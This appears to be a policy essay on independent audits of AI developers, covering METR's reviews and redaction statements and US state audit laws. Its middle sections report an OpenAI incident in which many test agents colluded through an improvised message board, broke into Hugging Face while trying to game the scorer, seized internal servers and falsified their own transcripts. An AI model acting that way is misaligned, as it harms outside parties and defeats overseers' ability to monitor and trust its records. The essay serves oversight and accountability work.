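In both cases METR published two reviews, one of the report it first received and one that took account of Anthropic's revisions. METR (2026) recommends that readers of the Opus 4.6 reviews start with the first. Anthropic's revisions had led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones, so reading only the second review would give too favourable an impression of Anthropic's original work.

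Anthropic could have vetoed any of these 2026 reviews but didn't, although in March METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Throughout both projects, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide and therefore less dangerous.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had previously checked a developer's argument, but for this report it made its own assessment of whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

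Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the evidence included incidents that companies reported privately and their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which runs to more than 300 pages according to Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

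METR opened its summary with a redaction summary statement, in which an auditor tells the public whether removed information mattered to its conclusions. It said that, apart from the cases it marked in the report, nothing the four companies had redacted was "important to our conclusions".

None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. However, a company could silently leave the pilot at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.

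### What the statement can and cannot prove

Suppose one of these companies had discovered an agent disabling its monitoring software and wanted to keep this quiet. It could choose not to tell METR, and the redaction summary statement would still be true, because it covers only information that METR received and then removed.

If the company did tell METR, it could later withdraw. The order of the process suggests that it could read METR's private report about it before deciding, so the option to withdraw without public notice is close to a veto over the findings about that company. The public would not necessarily learn that the company had taken part, so a list of four participants can't show whether there had been a fifth.

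The company could also stay and ask METR to redact the incident. METR would mention the redaction only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it admits was "a subjective judgment call". An agent disabling its monitoring would very likely have qualified. But companies had a number of smaller supporting details removed, which METR didn't note individually. Each may have been unimportant by itself, but several together could worry a reader more than METR's summary would.

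Whether an omitted fact is material also depends on the question a reader wants to answer. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities. Omitting a fact that makes one company look worse than the others might not affect a conclusion about all four, but the fact would matter to a customer choosing between them.

Finally, METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. An editor would often cut such a claim anyway, but METR's reason is uncomfortable. It says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and an evaluator can depend on a company for access even without a financial stake in it. The same concern led METR to set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.

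METR says in its defence that the pilot gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier arrangements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. It stands by its conclusions, but accepts that it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability". This is fair, though the terms did not improve in every respect. Anthropic could have blocked the March review, but the public knew about that review. The pilot's terms gave no company the power to block the report, but they let any company withdraw unnoticed. METR may have had to allow this to get four competitors to join an exercise that nobody had tried before. Now that the companies have been through it once, METR could announce the participants at the start of the next round and report any withdrawals, without disclosing why a company left.

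### When most of the evidence is missing

METR's later work for Anthropic was a harder test of the redaction summary statement. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would see it and publish their evidence and conclusions instead. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR had begun under older terms, came out five days later. The reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal report. They disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and had made no redactions.

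METR used the new access to write *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

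This unfavourable statement from November is a reason to trust the favourable ones more. If METR had always reported that nothing important was missing, readers could not have distinguished a real finding from a courtesy to the company. But readers can do little with such a warning. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they couldn't see it.

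A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it didn't show how close the figure was to two.

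Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra thinks outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from one that a company chose for being friendly. Cotra also wants developers to learn safety methods from one another's published evidence, because they find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately.

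Anthropic's reason for the November redactions conflicts with that last aim. A description of how a company trains its models might help a rival make its own models safer, but it might also help the rival build stronger models sooner. That risk is a good reason to withhold training methods, but a weaker reason to withhold other information, such as how staff answered a survey. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable and notes that METR did not publish its prompts or code when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents in August 2026.

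A second evaluator could help when evidence really is too risky to publish. Anthropic is already working with two others, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. If another team with the right expertise read the same redacted evidence and wrote its conclusions before seeing METR's, the public could learn whether the two teams agreed without seeing the evidence. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had not chosen both teams.

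## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports mostly concerned harm that had not happened. In the summer of 2026, METR investigated an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out, and OpenAI set the limits of the investigation.

In July, during routine tests, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report says the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between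 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

### The terms

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms. The team would answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, whose answer could shift some blame from the models to the test. It was worth asking because ExploitGym's creators estimate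 that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

The agreement covered events from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access that day to the server that later hosted the message board, and the end date because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. METR could not check the first reason, but the agents' records and Hugging Face's account supported the second.

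The team worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits, though OpenAI had planned for two days. OpenAI provided 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. It also provided about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

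The team also could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to analyse the evidence. METR valued this at about $400,000.

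OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private report to the company, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated in its redaction summary that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some edits in response. Readers can't easily judge the effect of those edits because changes in wording, unlike redactions, aren't visible.

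### What the investigators could not examine

The agreement put every other question out of scope, including:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and how OpenAI could correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended
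- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, and whether its planned fixes would work
- the message boards that agents had used during training since May
- the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether agents had used the main message board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report addresses several of these points, but METR did not see it before publication and did not check its claims. The two reports came out on the same day, so a reader could easily assume that each supported the other.

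The most important omission may be OpenAI's own conduct. According to its report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised them that they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, staff took the server offline after discovering that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made some security changes and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The events that led to the Hugging Face attack began the next day.

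These decisions fell within the agreed dates, but METR could not assess them because the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the message board's significance at the time. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An outside investigator would also want to know who saw the alert, what they understood and why they let the test continue.

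The end date excluded another serious event. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to the server and then took control of a connected part of OpenAI's cloud systems. This may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face to someone worried about AI escaping human control, since agents with that much power over a developer's systems might be able to interfere with the tools that monitor them. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. But CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so its work doesn't replace an independent audit.

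### Tracing 100 messages

During the first visit, OpenAI gave the team about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. OpenAI's staff had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This is a sensible way to start, but it tends to find activity investigators already know about.

On the second visit, the team tested how much the selection of transcripts had missed. It drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the team identified the agent behind only three of them. OpenAI searched more carefully and identified six. OpenAI then ran a larger test on about 300 messages clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of them to agents in the selection. Allowing for agents that the search had overlooked, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30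 percent of the activity.

OpenAI then prepared a larger set containing every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. The set had 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. Selecting transcripts by a simple rule was a better method because nobody had to judge which ones were relevant, and METR could see exactly what the rule would leave out.

The team repeated its test with 100 new messages and all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. It traced 93 of the messages to the exact actions that produced them. For six more it found the agent but not the action, and it could not trace the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The sample supports a slightly weaker claim, because tracing 99 of 100 random messages to those agents gives a 95 percent confidence interval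 of about 94.6 percent to almost 100 percent. METR also found that many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so it estimated that they recorded a little over 90 percent of the activity.

As with Facebook's incomplete data, the gap became visible only through comparison with a separate record, the list of messages, but OpenAI supplied that list too. The messages came from one section of the server, which OpenAI estimated held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication that passed through the server. METR thought the estimate was consistent with what it had seen but did not investigate it carefully. The test also could not measure some files that agents exchanged through outside services.

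To hide an agent from this test, OpenAI would have had to remove the agent's transcript and messages, then edit the transcripts of other agents that had read those messages. That would be difficult to do consistently across more than a thousand long records, and METR noticed no sign of it. The test therefore makes deliberate concealment less likely, although its main purpose was to find accidental gaps.

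### An honest attestation about a false record

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no evidence to the contrary. But in at least 96 of them, or about 7 percent, the agents had falsified entries about what they had done or what results they had received. They did this because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating.

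All the falsified entries METR found were small, obvious experiments. It looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but it could not rule them out, because its automated search had missed some cases the team already knew about and a successful falsification is by design harder to detect. An earlier search for deception had missed the problem entirely, and the team discovered it only on the third visit, which was not part of the original plan.

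Suppose an agent does something forbidden and makes its transcript show a harmless command instead. OpenAI could give the auditor an exact copy of that transcript and truthfully attest that it had removed nothing, but the record would still be false. OpenAI may know no more than the auditor about what the agent did. A tamper-evident log would not reveal the false entry either, because it only detects changes made after an entry is recorded, and this one was false when the system first recorded it.

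An integrity attestation would be more useful if it described how the system made the record and who, or what, could have changed it. For example, OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough access to edit or delete messages. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the board, partly because they had little reason to, but could not rule it out. A copy made on 13 July would have been more reliable. Developers should therefore preserve evidence as soon as they suspect that an agent has misbehaved, before they know how serious the incident is.

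An auditor can also compare the record with one the agents could not reach. METR did this in a small way when it checked the end of the attack against Hugging Face's account. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had reconstructed roughly 17,600 automated actions from its side, so a more thorough comparison might have been possible. An investigator could draw 100 of those actions at random and look for them in OpenAI's transcripts, as METR did with the messages. Hugging Face would have to agree, and it might reasonably want to protect its customers' data, but it had a strong interest in learning what happened.

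### Relying on a suspect to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or word fragments) long. Three people could read only a small part of them in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also powered about 5 percent of the attackers. These agents searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team then read selected passages and tried to verify the most important findings.

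The analysis agents made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis agent failed to say clearly that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

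METR found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed. The risk of undetected lying is hard to dismiss because the model had just cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was forbidden. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. The shortage of time therefore made the findings less reliable as well as less complete.

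The team could have had a second model, from another developer, repeat part of the analysis, and then concentrated on the points where the two models disagreed. If OpenAI objected to sending its models' raw reasoning to a competitor, it could let investigators run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on a computer at its offices. Such a model might be less capable, but it would have no connection to the incident, and the transcripts would stay on site.

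### How the access compared with METR's own proposal

METR had published a proposal in July for investigating incidents like this one. It wanted companies to keep systematic records of misbehaviour by AI agents and to open the most serious cases to investigations that independent researchers would lead, or at least review in depth. The Decoder's account of the proposal makes it possible to compare what METR thought a full investigation needed with what it got:

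| METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but no access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90 percent of activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
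| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

The access METR received came closest to what it had proposed for transcripts and interviews, which helped it describe what the agents did. It lacked the access it needed to explain why they did it. For example, METR had good evidence that impossible tasks encouraged cheating. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds, from OpenAI's report, that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22 percent. But to measure how much the impossible tasks contributed, an investigator would need to give the main model solvable tasks under the same conditions and see whether it still looked for ways to cheat.

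Training is another possible cause. An OpenAI researcher told the team that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. METR could not pursue this. OpenAI then disclosed in its report that it had trained the main model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other abilities. The public now knows of a plausible cause that no independent investigator has tested.

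OpenAI had a good security reason to lock away a model that had just taken part in a major attack. Letting METR run the model in late July would have meant relying on the same kind of isolation that had recently failed. This reason becomes weaker with time. OpenAI kept the model's weights in restricted storage, so it could still let investigators test the model on computers with no network connection. OpenAI cited trade secrets when it redacted information about training, but an investigator bound to secrecy could examine the training data without publishing a description of it.

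### Whether it set a good precedent

METR thanked OpenAI and said the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for similar outside investigations. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that many people in AI safety have called for wider access, so that evaluators can investigate such incidents thoroughly. The terms of the August investigation are open to obvious objections. Three people had six days, they could not use the model that did most of the damage, and none of their seven questions concerned the decisions of OpenAI's managers or security staff.

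OpenAI behaved better during the investigation than these terms suggest. It brought the team in while its own inquiry was still under way. When METR wrote in its first draft that the data was too uncertain for confident conclusions, OpenAI invited the team back. METR then asked for broader data but offered to publish without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI at first accepted that offer, saying that assembling everything would take too long. After the second visit showed that most of the activity was missing, OpenAI collected the broader data and invited the team back again. It also raised the team's text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

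If OpenAI had only wanted a favourable headline, it could have stopped after the first visit. The additional visits led METR to rewrite much of its report, and the last one revealed that agents had falsified records, which was unflattering to OpenAI. But OpenAI provided the extra evidence only on questions it had already accepted. It did not extend the dates or add the safeguards to the list of questions.

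According to The Decoder, METR thought narrower first investigations could be useful for providing basic facts quickly. The August report did this well. It came out about six weeks after the attack ended and corrected the common belief that the agents were looking for answers to the test. It would set a good precedent if other companies treated it as a first stage and agreed in advance to a second, but a poor one if they treated it as a complete investigation.

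METR's praise deserves less weight than its evidence. METR says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions. It was right to disclose this pressure and to insist on publishing the scope and terms, without which outsiders would not have known what OpenAI had excluded.

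### Three dismissals

About five weeks after the report was published, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the incident. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

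OpenAI repeated this on 9 October and called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that all three researchers had violated its policies more than once.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. OpenAI told Wang that it was dismissing her because she had access to an executive's email. She says the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

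In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, checked in with his managers and understood that senior people supported the work. All three deny leaking information for a press article about OpenAI's models.

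On the METR investigation, the letter says that "internal policies were being developed in real time" and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies". Both descriptions may be partly true. A general ban on sharing trade secrets can be clear even when nobody has decided how it applies to an investigator who is entitled to see unredacted transcripts. The dated policies and Korbak's messages to METR would probably settle much of the dispute.

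In its public statements in October, OpenAI did not say what information was involved, who received it or which rules the researchers had broken. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. But OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that some of it concerned that work. METR declined to comment.

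The public evidence doesn't establish Balesni's claim that the dismissals were "pretextual". OpenAI may have found serious breaches that it cannot describe without revealing the secrets involved, and employers often have good reasons not to discuss former staff in public. Those reasons are much weaker when the employee is the one asking, since he already knows the information. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI could have told him privately which messages had broken which rule.

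The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. OpenAI replied that it "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to expand evaluators' access. In December, Apollo Research complained that OpenAI had narrowed its assessment, which made the researchers' fear look more plausible. OpenAI disputes the complaint, and no public evidence links the alleged narrowing to the dismissals.

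*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty US House Democrats had also taken up the case. They had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and wanted the company to keep its model pause in place until independent oversight existed.

### Rules for the people who help an auditor

The dismissals came too late to affect METR's August report, but they could affect the next investigation even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An audit agreement lets the auditor receive information, but it doesn't necessarily specify what employees may say or protect them if a manager later decides they said too much. If employees don't know what they may say and could lose their jobs for saying too much, it is safest for them to answer narrowly and volunteer nothing.

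That would have hurt the August investigation badly. METR could not search OpenAI's systems, so it relied on staff to find data, explain how they had selected it and suggest what else to request. Several researchers also told the team that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period under investigation. OpenAI disclosed some of this itself at a security conference in August. But a nervous employee might have refused to discuss anything before 26 June and still complied with the agreement.

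An auditor may not notice this kind of loss. Auditors can see when a paragraph has been blacked out, and they have an email when a request is refused. But if an engineer decides not to mention a second dataset, they have no reason to ask for it.

Companies still need rules for these conversations. An employee who works closely with an auditor may come to trust them and share details the audit does not require, and METR's own security lapses show that even a careful auditor can expose data. Companies should put the rules in writing before the auditor arrives. The rules could list the subjects staff may discuss freely and name someone to decide doubtful cases within hours and record each decision. The record would give employees who followed a decision proof that they had permission, and give the company proof of a breach if someone ignored one.

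The three researchers asked for something similar when they urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI has written publicly about the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers, but its employees need equally clear terms for talking to auditors. The audit agreement could include these terms so that the auditor knows what staff may say. It could also require the company to tell the auditor if it disciplines anyone over contact with the audit. The auditor could then ask whether other employees had become less willing to talk, and report any effect on the evidence, without having to judge the disciplinary case.

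## Redaction and audit rules in California, New York and Illinois

METR and OpenAI negotiated the terms of the Hugging Face investigation themselves, but three US states have written some rules for outside scrutiny into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, require developers of advanced models to publish documents about catastrophic risk and limit what they may redact. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has similar rules and also requires an annual independent audit.

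All three laws cover developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. California's law has applied since January 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later.

The main document is a "frontier AI framework", in which a large developer describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helps someone make a biological weapon or evades its developer's control. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in it.

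### What a developer may black out

The three laws have almost identical redaction clauses. A developer may make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. "Necessary" is a demanding standard, so if one number in a paragraph is a trade secret, the developer can remove the number but would struggle to justify removing the whole paragraph.

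Personal privacy is not a listed ground for redaction. New York's original text let developers redact to protect employees or customers, but privacy now justifies redaction only if another law requires the secrecy. This probably matters little, since these documents describe models and procedures rather than people.

The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The qualifier has a legitimate purpose, since rivals would learn that a method exists if a developer noted that it had removed "a method for training models on their own mistakes". METR had the same difficulty with some of Anthropic's redactions in November.

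The weakness is that the developer decides how much it can safely say about its redactions. It could write only "confidential", and readers could not tell whether it could have said more. The laws could have set a minimum, such as the ground for each redaction and the number of words removed. Those details would rarely reveal a secret, and they would show readers whether a developer had cut a phrase or ten pages.

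Developers must also keep the unredacted information for five years. This preserves evidence for a later investigation, but the clause gives no one a right to see it. The penalty clauses also don't list failure to keep the information as a violation, so an attorney general would have to argue that the failure breached some other duty.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
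| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| How long the developer keeps the full text | Five years | Five years | Five years, but the audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

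### Stronger rules that did not survive

New York briefly had a stronger law. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, holds the text that became law in December 2025 as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Developers had to publish a safety protocol, the forerunner of the framework, and could redact the public version, including to protect trade secrets. But if the attorney general or the state's homeland security division asked for the protocol, the developer could make redactions "only to the extent required by federal law", so trade secrecy alone did not justify withholding a passage from the state.

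That version also banned materially misleading omissions, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and let courts order a developer to comply. The amendment removed all of this. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amended act as closer to California's law.

The version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of California's bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary that fairly presented the outcome "in all material respects". Legislators deleted the requirement before the bill passed. Unlike that draft, Illinois's law does not require auditors to report directly to the state.

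### How the Illinois audit works

A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, misleading statements and redactions. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, so a large accounting firm might qualify by hiring specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result.

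The developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, argues that auditors have their reputations to protect, and cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's books. The example is less reassuring than the group suggests, because fear for its reputation did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the books.

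The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under it. METR had to negotiate for this kind of access to Anthropic's reports. The developer may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, other confidential business information, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, stop the auditor from keeping or removing material, and require confidentiality.

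These limits resemble the terms that Cybergenetics offered for inspecting its DNA software in New Jersey. Those terms at least allowed handwritten notes, but Illinois's wording might let a developer ban all notes. The Act doesn't require the protocols to be reasonable, and it names no one to settle disputes about them during the audit.

A developer would still struggle to justify a complete ban on notes. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and in accounting these require auditors to document the evidence for their conclusions. Without notes, an auditor also could not easily defend its findings if the developer disputed them months later. It would be better to let the auditor take notes and store them on the developer's premises in a file that only the auditor can open.

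The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- who carried out the audit, any conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor managed them
- the method and the nature of the information reviewed
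- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The auditor signs the report before the developer redacts it, so the signature does not cover the redactions. The Act does not require the auditor to read the public version and state whether the missing text matters, although METR did this for Anthropic using four criteria. An auditor could ask for the right to do this in its contract, and a developer whose redactions were fair would lose little by agreeing.

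### One passage from auditor to public

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to using monitoring software to check every AI agent that can access its model weights. The auditor finds that for six weeks the software skipped agents launched from a particular internal tool, and that the problem is only partly fixed. The auditor describes this in one paragraph of its report.

| Reader | What the reader can see |
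|---|---|
| Developer | The underlying records and the full paragraph |
| Auditor | The records it needs, perhaps only on the developer's premises, and the full paragraph |
| State agency | The paragraph as redacted by the developer |
| Attorney general | The paragraph as redacted by the developer |
| Public | The paragraph as redacted by the developer, and the summary |

The agency is the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. While the gap is open, the developer has a good reason to hide the tool's name from the public, because an attacker could use it, but no comparable reason to hide that the gap lasted six weeks or that it broke a published promise. If the developer replaces the whole paragraph with "security finding, removed for cybersecurity", officials cannot tell whether the lapse was trivial or serious.

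Officials might learn about the gap in other ways. Large developers must send the agency summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. But the developer writes these summaries and could leave out the gap if its risk assessment had not covered it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The gap alone would not qualify, but a model's deception of the developer to evade monitoring would, if it materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

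An employee could also tell the state about the gap. The Act bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop safety staff from reporting violations to the agency or the attorney general. This protection seems to cover the developer's staff but not the auditor's, so a strict confidentiality agreement might prevent the auditor from warning officials.

Employees who help the auditor have less certain protection. The Act protects disclosures to government bodies and certain colleagues, but does not list auditors. A separate change to Illinois's Whistleblower Act protects employees who disclose a violation in good faith and does not specify to whom, so it may protect an engineer who tells the auditor about the six-week gap. It would not clearly protect one who answers a question about something lawful that the company considers secret, the kind of dispute Tomek Korbak described at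 OpenAI.

### The state's redacted copy

Illinois's Act has two clauses on what the state receives. The first requires the developer to send the redacted report to the agency and the attorney general when publishing it. The second requires the developer to give them access to the report on request, "with redactions", subject to the grounds in the redaction clause. Read literally, the second clause lets officials request the redacted report they have already received.

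Illinois probably borrowed from New York's original law, which also required developers to keep a full copy for as long as a model was deployed plus five years, publish a version with "appropriate redactions", send that version to the state and provide access on request. In New York, the access requirement let officials see almost everything. Illinois kept the requirement but replaced the phrase that had given officials such broad access.

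The public-records exemption adds to the confusion. It covers "any unredacted version" of the audit report held by the agency or the attorney general, along with any of the auditor's notes and work papers that reach them, but it doesn't give them a right to these documents. Officials might receive the full report from a willing developer or a whistleblower, or as evidence in a lawsuit, and the exemption would then keep it from the public.

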